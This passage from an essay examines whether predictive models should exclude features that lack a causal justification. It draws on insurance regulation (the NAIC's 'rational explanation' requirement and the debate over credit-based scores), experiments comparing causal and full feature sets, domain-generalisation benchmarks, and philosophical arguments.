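Under the proposal, the developer who writes the justification also benefits if it passes, which can cause trouble even when the developer is honest. Rajput and colleagues describe a 2019 review that combined ten studies with 3.8 million participants and found that dog owners were 24% less likely to die during the period studied. Critics pointed out that the original analysis had not adjusted for confounders. The reviewers replied with some adjusted analyses and a biological rationale. They wrote that owning a dog can lower blood pressure, and that when dogs and owners look at each other, the owners have a hormonal response like that of mothers with infants. Both claims may be true, but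 they don't show whether healthier people are more likely to get a dog.

Rajput and colleagues also argue that plausibility is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough by weighing the risk of rejecting a useful feature against the risk of approving a shortcut. They want the person affected by the decision to do this. Developers have an incentive to accept weaker justifications, because rejecting a useful feature makes their product worse, while much of the harm from approving a shortcut falls on the people who rely on the model's predictions.

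Writing a persuasive account used to take time and some knowledge of the subject, so a detailed justification was at least a sign of effort. With language models, it takes little of either. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They did not study technical justifications, but a developer could use the same ability to draft fifty accounts of a feature, have another model act as the reviewer, and submit the account that did best.

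That process selects accounts for how convincing they are. In the formula above, this raises the chance that a shortcut will have a plausible account, perhaps to the same level as for a reliable feature. If so, a reviewer couldn't use an account's plausibility to tell the two apart. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may overestimate their own understanding when they can easily get answers from a search engine or an AI, so developers might come to believe the accounts their models write.

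Reviewers can use language models too. If a developer explains why fast music indicates a good police officer, a reviewer can ask a model for an equally good explanation of why slow music does, then check whether the developer's evidence favours either one.

### Conditions that make judgement better

The most promising change is to ask for the causal account before anyone knows what the model has learned. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists preregister their studies, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data, to expose gaps in their understanding. A developer could similarly record which features the model should use and whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

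The pneumonia project shows why recording expectations in advance could help. If the team had first asked doctors whether asthma should raise or lower a patient's risk of dying, the doctors would probably have said "raise", and the model's opposite answer would have counted as a failed prediction. In fact, the doctors learned of the pattern first and thought it was probably real. An advance list cannot include features that nobody anticipated, but a reviewer can see that they are missing from it and ask for stronger evidence before accepting a causal story about them.

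Explaining the opposite result also helps. Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias weakened but did not disappear when people had to explain how an experiment could have turned out the other way. *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, which reports another version of the firefighter experiment, suggests that this helps because people's beliefs depend partly on which causal arguments come to mind most readily.

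Asking for too many arguments can backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment about a historical war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who gave two thoughts about an alternative outcome considered it more likely, while those who had to give ten considered it less likely, apparently because they found the task so hard. A review form should therefore ask for one or two good reasons why the feature might fail.

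Reviewers may also benefit from learning about the bias. In 1975 Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false scores on a test of telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after learning that the scores were false, people continued to rate their own ability in line with them. When the researchers also explained how such beliefs survive, the beliefs generally disappeared.

There is less direct evidence for using independent reviewers, but the firefighter experiment gives some support. Students who had written an explanation held on to the false belief more firmly than students who hadn't, so the person who wrote an account is a poor judge of it. Reading someone else's explanation can also make a result seem obvious, so independence alone isn't enough. Reviewers should write down what they think of a feature before seeing the developer's account or each other's opinions, much as the dermatologists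 in DeGrave's audit did.

A regulator could also measure how well its reviewers judge causal accounts. It could mix the developers' accounts with equally polished ones for features it already knows are shortcuts, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers approve 80% of the known shortcuts and 95% of the reliable features, their approval is no stronger evidence that a feature is reliable than the plausible account in the earlier example.

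## Insurance regulation, where a rational explanation is already requested

US insurance regulators already ask for a justification much like the one in the proposal. When a company prices car or home insurance with a statistical model, a state reviewer may ask why each variable should make losses more or less likely. The request appears in *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint organisation.

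### What a reviewer can ask about a rating variable

A rating variable is a characteristic, such as a driver's age, that an insurer uses to adjust a base price. Each value of the variable has a rating factor, usually a number that multiplies the price. With invented figures, a base price of $600, a factor of 1.5 for a young driver and a factor of 0.8 for good credit give a premium of

600 × 1.5 × 0.8 = $720

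Insurers mostly estimate these factors with generalized linear models, or GLMs. A common form is

log(expected loss) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a variable and each b is a weight. Raising a variable by one unit multiplies the expected loss by e^b, so a weight of 0.405 gives the young driver's factor of 1.5. Recovery is much easier here than with an image model, because people choose and name the variables before they fit the model.

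State laws typically forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The white paper does not change those laws. It lists nearly 80 items of information that could help a reviewer apply them, ranked from level 1, which a reviewer needs to begin, to level 4, which a reviewer typically requests only when there are serious concerns. These are the items closest to the proposal:

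| What the reviewer can request | Level |
|---|---|
| A comparison of the model's predictions with actual results in validation data | 1 |
| An account of how the variables in the pricing plan relate to the risk of loss | 2 |
| A description of how the insurer tested the model's stability over time | 2 |
| A rational explanation of why an increase in each variable should raise or lower losses | 3 |
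| A list of the variables the insurer considered and left out | 4 |

The white paper says that the explanation of each variable should go beyond correlation, but that "proving causation is neither practical nor expected". If an insurer has no explanation, the reviewer may look more closely at the variable but does not have to reject it.

The glossary defines a rational explanation as "a plausible narrative" that connects the variable to real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to losses. A consumer or other educated layperson should easily understand the explanation, and it should give enough confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary".

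The white paper gives two reasons for wanting such a narrative. A regulator can use it to defend an approved price to a consumer, a legislator or a journalist. It can also make the regulator more confident that a correlation is not "spurious, temporary, or limited to the specific datasets analyzed".

A plausible narrative works well for defending a price, but it is much weaker evidence that a correlation will last, because people can easily explain false results too, as the firefighter experiments showed. The definition is close to the weak version of the proposal, since it does not require the insurer to argue that the link will hold among future customers. The insurer does have to explain the direction of each effect. That would be a real test if the insurer had to record the expected direction before fitting the model, but the white paper doesn't include this requirement.

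### How "causal understanding" became "rational explanation"

Regulators were considering causality before they wrote the white paper. In a November 2017 draft, an NAIC working group asked whether rating variables should need specific levels of correlation or causality (Carrier Management, 2018).

The October 2019 draft of the white paper went furthest. *R Street Comments on CASTF Predictive Model White Paper* (2019), a letter from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the draft had reviewers ask insurers to document their "basic, causal understanding" of how variables relate to risk. The draft acknowledged that this went beyond what actuaries' professional standards required.

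Parts of that draft already used milder language. The American Academy of Actuaries' *CASTF Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper* (2019), another comment letter, noted that two items referred to a "rational" relationship or explanation, and found this less precise than requiring variables to be related to expected losses. Elsewhere the regulators had asked for a "logical and intuitive" link to cost, which they changed to "rational" in June 2020. Lehmann (2020), in *CAS Task Force Draft White Paper, Exposed 6-12-2020*, welcomed the change on behalf of R Street, because a statistically sound variable may be counter-intuitive.

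An NAIC task force adopted the white paper in September 2020, and the full NAIC adopted it in April 2021. The adopted text leaves the importance of causality versus correlation to possible future guidance.

Lehmann makes a good point, since a reviewer who insisted on intuitive links would have rejected the connection between lice and typhus. But "rational" allows any variable that someone can explain sensibly after seeing the result, so the new wording that protects surprising predictors also makes it easier for shortcuts to pass.

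### Murder, theft and wind damage

The white paper gives an example of a variable that needs explaining. If an insurer uses data on murder or theft to predict wind damage, it should provide support and a rational explanation. The white paper doesn't suggest what the explanation might be, but it is easy to invent one. Perhaps people in areas with more theft have less money to replace worn roofs, which are more likely to come off in a storm:

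```
theft  <--  local income  -->  roof condition  -->  wind damage
```

This account may be true, and theft would then be a reliable predictor for as long as the causal path held. But suppose a hailstorm damages most of the roofs in a district and the owners replace them. Theft would stay the same, but the next windstorm would do less damage than the model predicts.

The explanation is still useful because it mentions roofs. A reviewer can ask why the insurer doesn't use roof age instead, and whether theft still predicts wind damage among houses with roofs of the same age. If it does, the explanation is incomplete, and theft may be a proxy for something else.

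### The insurers' case

*The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), argues that the 2019 draft had no basis in law. According to NAMIC, courts judge a rating factor by how accurately it predicts losses, and have rejected the idea that an insurer must show a causal connection. NAMIC also argues that charging safer customers less is fair and helps keep insurers solvent. It considers the distinction between causal and non-causal variables ambiguous, and says legislatures should decide which accurate predictors to ban.

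Some state legislators also thought the regulators were exceeding their authority. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawmakers Rebuke Regulators On Rate Review Technology* reports the objections of their national group, NCOIL, which passed a resolution against part of the draft. Consumer Federation of America (2020) responded that insurers fund NCOIL and that its model laws always suit the industry.

R Street's objections were more practical. It argued that causality is notoriously hard to prove, that regulators should examine rates rather than the models behind them, and that companies might withdraw models if they had to disclose trade secrets. It also pointed out that the regulators had not shown the new requests would help consumers.

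The legal argument concerns what regulators may demand, and doesn't settle whether a correlation will last. A factor can predict past claims accurately and still fail to predict next year's. Insurers have some protection because they can refit their models as new claims arrive. Refitting may remove a temporary correlation, although some customers will have paid too much in the meantime. Developers of medical or hiring models often receive much less feedback about their mistakes.

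### Data dredging and proxies

Regulators were particularly worried about data dredging, which means testing many variables and reporting only those that look significant. The white paper imagines an insurer that tests 1,000 similar variables and selects the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real link. If none of the variables had anything to do with losses, and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.001 is

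1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If the insurer had tested only one useless variable, the chance would have been 0.001. The selected variable would look the same in both cases, and the insurer could give the same explanation for it. A reviewer would need the list of discarded variables to tell the cases apart, but the white paper puts that list at level 4, below the explanation.

Consumer advocates were more concerned about proxies, variables that stand in for a characteristic such as race. In June 2020 the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, called for a model law that would treat disparate impact as unfair discrimination. It used "disparate impact" to mean practices that disadvantage a protected group, intentionally or not (CEJ, 2020).

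Requiring a rational explanation gives little protection against proxies. If people with low incomes do replace their roofs later, an insurer has a sound reason for using income to predict wind damage. Income would meet the requirement, yet using it would raise prices for any racial group with lower incomes on average. The adopted white paper left guidance on proxies and disparate impact for later.

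### What actuaries have to show

Actuaries in the US follow the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12*, which took effect in May 2006. According to the standard, as quoted in the American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022), an actuary should choose characteristics that are related to expected outcomes. The actuary can demonstrate the relationship with a correlation, and it is "not necessary" to establish cause and effect.

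To illustrate the difficulty, the Academy's brief describes a 17-year-old who loses control of a car on a rainy night. Inexperience, darkness and rain all correlate with crashes, but a predictive model cannot show that any of them caused this accident. A strict causal standard might also eliminate useful incentives, such as a discount for taking a driving course.

A Colorado bill introduced in 2021 would have required insurers to show that external data and predictive models had a direct causal relationship to losses. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law.

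The American Academy of Actuaries thinks rational explanations could be a useful compromise between correlation and proof of causation, but warns that people will interpret them subjectively unless someone sets clear criteria. *Correlation vs. Causation*, a presentation to the NAIC task force by Andrews, Heppen and colleagues (2022), listed those criteria as work still to be done. Without them, a request for a rational explanation can become almost empty. The Academy had earlier suggested, in its letter *CASTF Draft* (2020), that a link to losses in historical data is itself a key rational relationship, which could let an insurer explain a correlation by citing the same correlation.

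The Actuarial Standards Board's proposed revision of *Risk Classification* would add a brief discussion of rational explanation to the professional standard, along with new sections on unintended bias and protected classes. Comments were due by May 2024, and the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the revision as still in development during 2025.

### Credit-based insurance scores

A credit-based insurance score uses a person's credit history to predict insurance losses. Insurers adopted these scores because they correlated with losses, and people offered causal explanations later. The scores are therefore a good case for judging what a demand for such explanations would do.

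The correlation is well supported. Insurance Journal's *‘Disparate Impact’ Theory Provides No Support for Banning Credit-Based Scoring* (2005) describes a Texas Department of Insurance study that confirmed the scores helped insurers price car and home insurance more accurately. The study was controversial because average scores also differed between groups of people.

In 2007, Patrick Brockett and Linda Golden developed the explanation that credit-based insurance scores predict claims because traits such as a taste for risk affect how people handle both money and cars. Another explanation is that people who are short of money claim for small losses that others would pay for themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission concluded that year that the scores did predict claims, but that there was too little evidence to say which explanation, if any, was correct.

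Either account would probably satisfy the NAIC's definition, but they suggest different conditions under which the correlation could weaken. If the scores reflect carefulness, a recession could weaken it by making careful people miss payments. If they reflect a shortage of money, the correlation might hold through the recession but weaken when customers choose policies that don't cover small losses. A reviewer who accepted whichever account the insurer offered would not know which change to watch for.

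A score also combines many pieces of information into one variable. The white paper recommends that reviewers obtain a list of the score's inputs, but notes that the underlying data may not be readily available to them. An insurer could therefore give a sensible explanation for the score as a whole even if one of its inputs is a shortcut.

If regulators had gone further and insisted on an established cause, insurers would have had to do without a good predictor for years. R Street argues that credit-based scores helped insurers cover people they would once have turned away. In the 1980s, as many as half of the drivers in some states were in residual markets, which cover people whom ordinary insurers won't accept. By 2018, these markets had less than 0.1% of the business in 34 states. R Street attributes the improvement directly to models such as these scores, but a comparison over three decades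 cannot rule out other causes.

### What has happened in practice

Insurers noticed a change even before the NAIC adopted the white paper. R Street Institute's *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* reports that regulators in Maine had begun demanding details they had not requested before about models that use credit-based scores, and that insurers had seen changes in Washington too. These changes affected what insurers had to submit, but not necessarily which variables they used.

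NAIC staff now review models for states that request help. A June 2025 draft of their review manual (NAIC, 2025) limits this work mainly to the 20 largest insurance groups and to outside vendors operating in at least ten states. Each state can normally submit two new models a month. The state makes the decision, and the staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting any variable. They also do not test whether variables correlate with characteristics that insurers are not allowed to use.

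The staff's reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to count how often insurers have changed or dropped a variable because they couldn't explain it. The white paper gives no example of this. The request may have discouraged some insurers from filing strange variables, but that would be even harder to observe. The best existing example of the proposal therefore provides no public evidence for Benefit, the premise that rejecting unexplained features makes a model work better.

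Legislatures, in contrast, have openly restricted which variables insurers can use. Andrews and colleagues list California, Hawaii, Michigan and Massachusetts as states that limit the use of one or more characteristics, such as gender, credit history or education, in pricing car insurance. A good explanation does not exempt an insurer from these restrictions.

The request will also be harder to apply as models become more complex. NAIC's *Adaptation of the GLM Information Items* (2021) began extending the white paper to random forests. In a simple GLM, increasing a variable moves the prediction in one direction. In a random forest, the same increase can raise the predicted loss for one customer and lower it for another, so there may be no single direction to explain. The 2025 draft manual still had a checklist only for GLMs, with other checklists to follow. Many state insurance departments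 have no actuaries of their own, according to the white paper, so they may struggle to judge explanations of these models.

### What bank and medical-device regulators ask

Guidance for banks has put more weight on independent criticism of the whole model. In 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which gave the 1997 advice on credit scoring, and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk. They told banks to have people who had not built a model challenge its assumptions, examine the evidence for its methods and variables, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. A bank could not meet this requirement with a plausible narrative alone, but it did not have to explain every variable causally.

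In 2021, medical-device regulators in the US, Canada and the UK jointly published ten principles for machine learning that concentrate on data and testing. Developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep test data independent of training data, and test the device under clinically relevant conditions. The regulators do not ask developers to explain why each feature should predict the disease, but they do ask them to consider whether the training and test data share patients or sites. That advice would have been a useful warning to the teams that tested COVID-19 models on X-rays from the same sources as their training data.

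## What is gained and lost by excluding features without a causal justification

Insurance regulators have published no evidence on whether rejecting unexplained variables makes a model predict better, so support for the Benefit premise must come from elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers have tested a stricter version of the idea by comparing models that use only causes of the target with models that use every available feature. In theory, the models that use only causes should do better in the worst case, but in most tests on real data they have not.

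### Why a model that uses only causes should be safe

The theory assumes that the target's direct causes produce it in the same way everywhere. Everything else may change, including how common those causes are. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the guarantee that follows. Write R_Q(f) for the expected penalty of a model f on data from a distribution Q. Let S contain every distribution that someone could produce by setting the variables other than the target to any values at all. Then

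f_causal = the model f with the smallest value of [ max over Q in S of R_Q(f) ]

where f_causal is the best prediction of the target from its direct causes. No other model has a lower worst-case error.

The guarantee fails if the data leave out a direct cause, or if the mechanism that produces the target is different in the new setting. It also allows for changes of unlimited size, which makes it pessimistic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposure to dust makes a lung disease more severe, and that the disease raises the result of a blood test:

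severity = exposure + e

test result = severity + u + d

Here e and u are independent sources of random variation, each with variance 1, and d is the amount by which a laboratory's machine reads too high. In the training data, d is 0. A model that uses only exposure has a mean squared error of 1 at every laboratory. The best model that uses both averages exposure and the test result, and its mean squared error is 0.5 + 0.25d².

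| Machine reads too high by | Error using exposure only | Error using both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.5 |

Dropping the blood test helps only if the machine's error, d, is more than about 1.4. The theory sets no limit on d, so the model that uses only exposure ranks best under it, although a hospital with a reasonably accurate laboratory would do better with a model that uses both exposure and the blood test. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features predicted best only when the shift was strong.

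### Methods that search for stable features

A developer rarely knows all the direct causes of a target, but can look for features whose relationship to it stays the same across several domains, which are settings that supply data, such as hospitals or regions. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues proposed in 2016, fits a model to each possible set of features and checks whether the model's errors look alike in every domain. It discards the sets that fail and returns only the features that belong to all the remaining sets. If those sets have no feature in common, it returns nothing.

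With 25 features there are already 33.6 million sets to try, and an image has thousands of pixels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this search by training a network to build its own features. In its practical form, training minimises

sum over domains d of [ R_d(f) + λ × (slope of R_d(f) with respect to the final weight)² ]

The slope is zero in a domain when no small adjustment to the model's last step would reduce its error there. Training therefore favours features for which the same last step works best in every domain.

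Researchers often demonstrate invariant risk minimisation (IRM) with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of the pictures in one training domain and 80% in another, but in only 10% of the test pictures. Suppose shape gives the right label 75% of the time in all three. Colour gives odds of 9 to 1 in the first training domain and 4 to 1 in the second, so no single weight on colour is best in both. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in both. IRM should therefore learn to ignore colour, even though colour is the better predictor in training.

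These methods can learn only from differences between the training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that its baseline methods did well on coloured digits when colour helped predict the label and badly when the link between colour and label was reversed. Adding a domain with the reversed link to the training data brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

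On more realistic data, the specialised methods had little advantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best of them. They pointed out that developers have to choose between versions of a model without seeing the new domain, so a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose.

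### A test on 16 real tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the causal features themselves on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with named columns, so the features were easy to identify. For the main results, they trained about 42,000 models, then compared the models' accuracy in the training domains and in a domain that supplied no training data.

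They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected it. Their wider "arguably causal" group also included features that might be both causes and effects of the target, and features with a plausible but uncertain influence on it.

In the diabetes task, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change their habits and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attacks and strokes were anti-causal. Health insurance was also anti-causal, since the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get it. A model restricted to the causal features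 would not receive obesity as an input.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate both in and out of domain, within the margin of error. The difference in accuracy varied between tasks, as two of them show. The last row gives the approximate range of Nastl and Hardt's charts, which include a model that gives everyone the same answer.

| | Diabetes | Income |
|---|---|---|
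| All features | 25 | 23 |
| Arguably causal features | 17 | 15 |
| Causal features | 4 | 4 |
| Anti-causal features | 6 | 3 |
| How the domains differ | Race | Region of the US |
| Range of accuracy out of domain | About 1 point, near 83% | About 20 points, from 60% to 80% |

The range for diabetes is narrow because most people in the data do not have it, so a model can be right more than 80% of the time by always answering "no". In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models that used only causal features did little more than give everyone the most common answer. The conclusions did not change when Nastl and Hardt used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome.

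In seven tasks, the models that used every feature lost significantly less accuracy in a new domain than the models that used only causal features. The causal models lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where they gave every patient the same prediction.

Five of the tasks included anti-causal features. Models that used only these features did no better in domain than a model that always gives the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks, just as adding the blood test does in the example above when the machine's error is small.

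The specialised methods did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to use them, IRM and four similar methods never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks. Another search algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more likely an effect.

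### What the result means for the proposal

These experiments are strong evidence against a rule that allows only causal features. Such a rule could be perverse, since a lender who applied it to the income task would have to keep race and drop education. The task's four causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation did not qualify, because income can also affect them.

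The proposal is less strict, since a developer can justify using a feature that is an effect of the target by showing that the path from the target to the feature is conserved. High blood pressure would probably pass this test in the diabetes task. A reviewer who looked for conserved paths would therefore keep many of the features that made the larger models more accurate.

Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of the features in each task, and almost none predicted better out of domain than the full set. If the full set had contained a damaging shortcut, some of the subsets without it might have done better. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because 500 is a tiny share of the possible subsets and a random subset that drops a shortcut also drops useful features.

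The exception was predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where some subsets of the features beat the full set. All of those subsets lacked the feature recording which skill the question tested. That skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right, so removing a cause improved the model.

Nastl and Hardt offer a possible reason why using all available features works so well. If a new domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same risk as before, the best prediction for each person stays the same. Causal relationships can also vary more between places than the theory assumes. For example, smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

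They do not dispute the theory, only how often its assumptions hold in data like theirs. They give the pneumonia model and its asthma patients as a case where causal modelling may help. In another case, models trained on raw hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its information system in 2008. Models lost much less accuracy when researchers first combined different measurements of the same thing into clinical concepts chosen by experts. This is some support for excluding features without a causal justification, since the models did better when they could not rely on how staff had recorded a measurement.

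### Whether the tests include a harmful shift

A test can show the benefit of avoiding shortcuts only if those shortcuts fail on the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular tests do not meet this condition. On these tests, models that are more accurate in domain are usually more accurate out of domain too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers had interpreted this pattern to mean that harmful shortcuts were rare.

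In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) say that a test needs a new domain where the non-causal associations reverse or become much weaker. A test for a cow classifier would need many cows on sand, and preferably some camels on grass.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the widely used datasets they checked still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains that these datasets came from two well-known collections, one of them built by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. That ordinary training did well in that comparison is therefore poor evidence that it avoids shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest building better tests from events that disrupt the usual associations, such as a pandemic.

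Their argument may not fully explain Nastl and Hardt's results. The datasets that Stanford HAI describes contained images and text, not tables. Also, in two of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, models using only effects of the target performed poorly, which suggests that some associations had changed a great deal, but adding those effects to the causes still improved accuracy.

Tests chosen so that shortcuts fail measure how much harm a shortcut does when its association reverses, but they don't measure how likely a reversal is, which a developer also needs to know.

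### What average accuracy can hide

A model that does well on average in a new place may still do badly for many of the people there. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections, then tested them on a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on the first four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. But for a subset of 55,000 of the fifth collection's 71,433 X-rays, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the first four collections tended to do worse on that subset.

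A pattern can hold overall even when it reverses in three-quarters of the data. Suppose that model A is right for 80% of the patients in those three-quarters and model B for 82%. In the remaining quarter, A is right for 90% and B for 70%. A's overall accuracy is 82.5% and B's is 79%, so a hospital that compared averages would choose A, although B is more accurate in the group that contains most of the patients.

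The researchers found such subsets in several datasets, though the subsets varied widely in size. The table gives the largest subset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| What the models classified | Examples from the new domain | Largest subset with the reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, as normal or abnormal | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tissue images from one hospital, as tumour or normal | 146,722 | 60,000 |
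| Online comments, as toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife photographs, by species | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches, by the object shown | 3,929 | 250 |

The software searched for examples that would reverse the pattern, so finding some is not surprising in itself. To guard against chance, the researchers used one group of models to choose the examples and another to check the result. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the reversed subsets were not simply collections of hard cases.

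The X-ray subset also had some medical meaning, since models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. But nobody identified the shortcuts responsible, and other causes may have contributed. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break accuracy on the line. General vision-language models, which the researchers had not trained on these datasets, did not show the reversal. That may be only because both sets of images were new to these models, or because the models had already seen both.

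For the proposal, the main lesson is that average accuracy isn't enough to judge the effect of excluding a feature. Removing a hospital marker might lower average accuracy by two points and still help most patients. A developer would need to compare models with and without the marker on separate groups of patients. The experiment doesn't show that removing features would have helped the X-ray patients, because the researchers did not retrain any models without those features.

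### How hostile a shift has to be

The two sides reach different conclusions, but they agree that the size of the shift matters. Nastl and Hardt found that causal features predict best only under a strong shift, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that a test must reverse or greatly weaken an association to reveal the harm of relying on it. Whether excluding a feature helps therefore depends on how much its association with the outcome might change, and how likely that change is.

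A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) can be used to estimate the gain and loss in one case. Shape determined the label, and colour matched the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way was about 99% accurate on the training data but only 14% accurate on the test data. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

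Ignoring colour therefore costs 14 percentage points while the association holds and gains 71 if it reverses. If p is the chance of a reversal, the two models have the same expected accuracy when

99 − 85p = 85

which gives a p of about 0.16. If a reversal is less likely than about one in six, the developer does better on average by keeping colour. If it is more likely, or if errors after a reversal would be especially harmful, the developer should drop it.

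The insurers' argument that rating factors should be judged by their accuracy is therefore most convincing where conditions change slowly and companies can refit their models. It is weaker where people have a reason to manipulate a feature, as job applicants do, and where using the model changes the process that produced the data, as in the asthma case.

### Is there a principled reason to require causes?

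Some philosophers doubt that developers should have to reason causally. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* (Broadbent and Grote, 2022) discusses whether epidemiologists should allow machine learning only within a framework of causal inference. The usual worry is that a model can find a feature that predicts an outcome even though changing that feature wouldn't change the outcome. For example, a barometer helps predict storms, but moving its needle doesn't prevent them.

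Broadbent and Grote's main example is a model that the AI company DeepMind built from US veterans' medical records to predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Its developers wanted to predict the injury accurately, not to learn what causes it. They used causal knowledge to spot spurious correlations, but only to improve the model. Broadbent and Grote consider four grounds for requiring more than this, and conclude that each supports caution but not a prohibition.

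One argument for requiring a causal justification is that, by some definitions, an association that still holds after an intervention is causal, so anyone who predicts the result of an intervention is making a causal claim. Broadbent and Grote reply that this doesn't limit how a researcher discovers the association. Defining causal claims as those that come from an approved method could add a limit, but the choice of method would then need a separate argument. Supporters of the requirement can accept this reply, because their concern is whether an association will last, whatever people call it.

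The metaphysical argument for seeking causes is that a hidden causal reality produces the associations people observe, so research that ignores it is incomplete. Broadbent and Grote answer that philosophers disagree about what causation is, and that science should not depend on one side being right. Requiring a causal justification for a model's features doesn't mean taking a side. Hill declined to define causation, and a reviewer doesn't need a theory of causation to ask whether a hospital will keep using the same X-ray markers.

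The epistemological ground, which is more serious, is that nobody is justified in relying on a prediction about an intervention without suitable causal reasoning. Broadbent and Grote reply that people are often wrong about causes, and often trust things they don't understand because those things have worked. Doctors, for example, use anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work. Poor understanding is also a reason to explore new methods, because a rule based on current knowledge may prevent people from correcting that knowledge. A belief that women cannot run marathons would be hard to disprove if race organisers used it to exclude women.

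A good record supports a method only in conditions like those in which it has already worked, so it cannot by itself rule out a shortcut. Doctors have used anaesthetics on many kinds of patients in many hospitals, and they can see almost immediately whether a patient is unconscious. The COVID-19 models also had excellent records, but on X-rays from the same sources as their training data.

However, this answer does not show that a developer must supply an explanation. The heart drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial increased deaths even though their mechanism was convincing, and anaesthetics work even though their mechanism is not fully understood. In both cases, doctors learned more from what happened to patients than from the explanation. If AI reviewers are to follow medicine's example, they should sometimes accept an unexplained feature that has worked in sufficiently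 varied conditions.

The pragmatic argument is that looking for causes is the most practical way to find useful interventions, even if other ways exist. Broadbent and Grote accept that this may often be true, but say it justifies a rule of thumb, not a general restriction on research. A regulator can reasonably reply that many safety rules are rules of thumb. Drivers have to obey a speed limit even when going faster would be safe, because officials cannot judge every journey separately.

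Broadbent and Grote's main argument for not requiring a causal model in advance is that machine learning may find useful categories that epidemiologists do not have yet, whereas the requirement would force researchers to use existing ones. For example, there might be several kinds of obesity with different causes. A model might also recommend an odd mixture of food prices, exercise and television programmes that reduces obesity for reasons nobody can explain.

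A requirement that applies only when a developer releases a model would leave researchers free to discover predictive features that no one can yet explain. It could still delay the use of those features, and developers might stop looking for ones they did not expect to get approved. Allowing limited trials of unexplained features would reduce this problem and produce the evidence needed to decide whether the features work.

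### Useful features that nobody can describe

Some features may never have an explanation that people can understand. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the features models rely on are imperceptible to people, citing a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier misidentify the object in each one. They then labelled each photograph with the classifier's wrong answer and trained a new classifier on the altered photographs. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier did fairly well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the imperceptible patterns must have contained real information about the objects.

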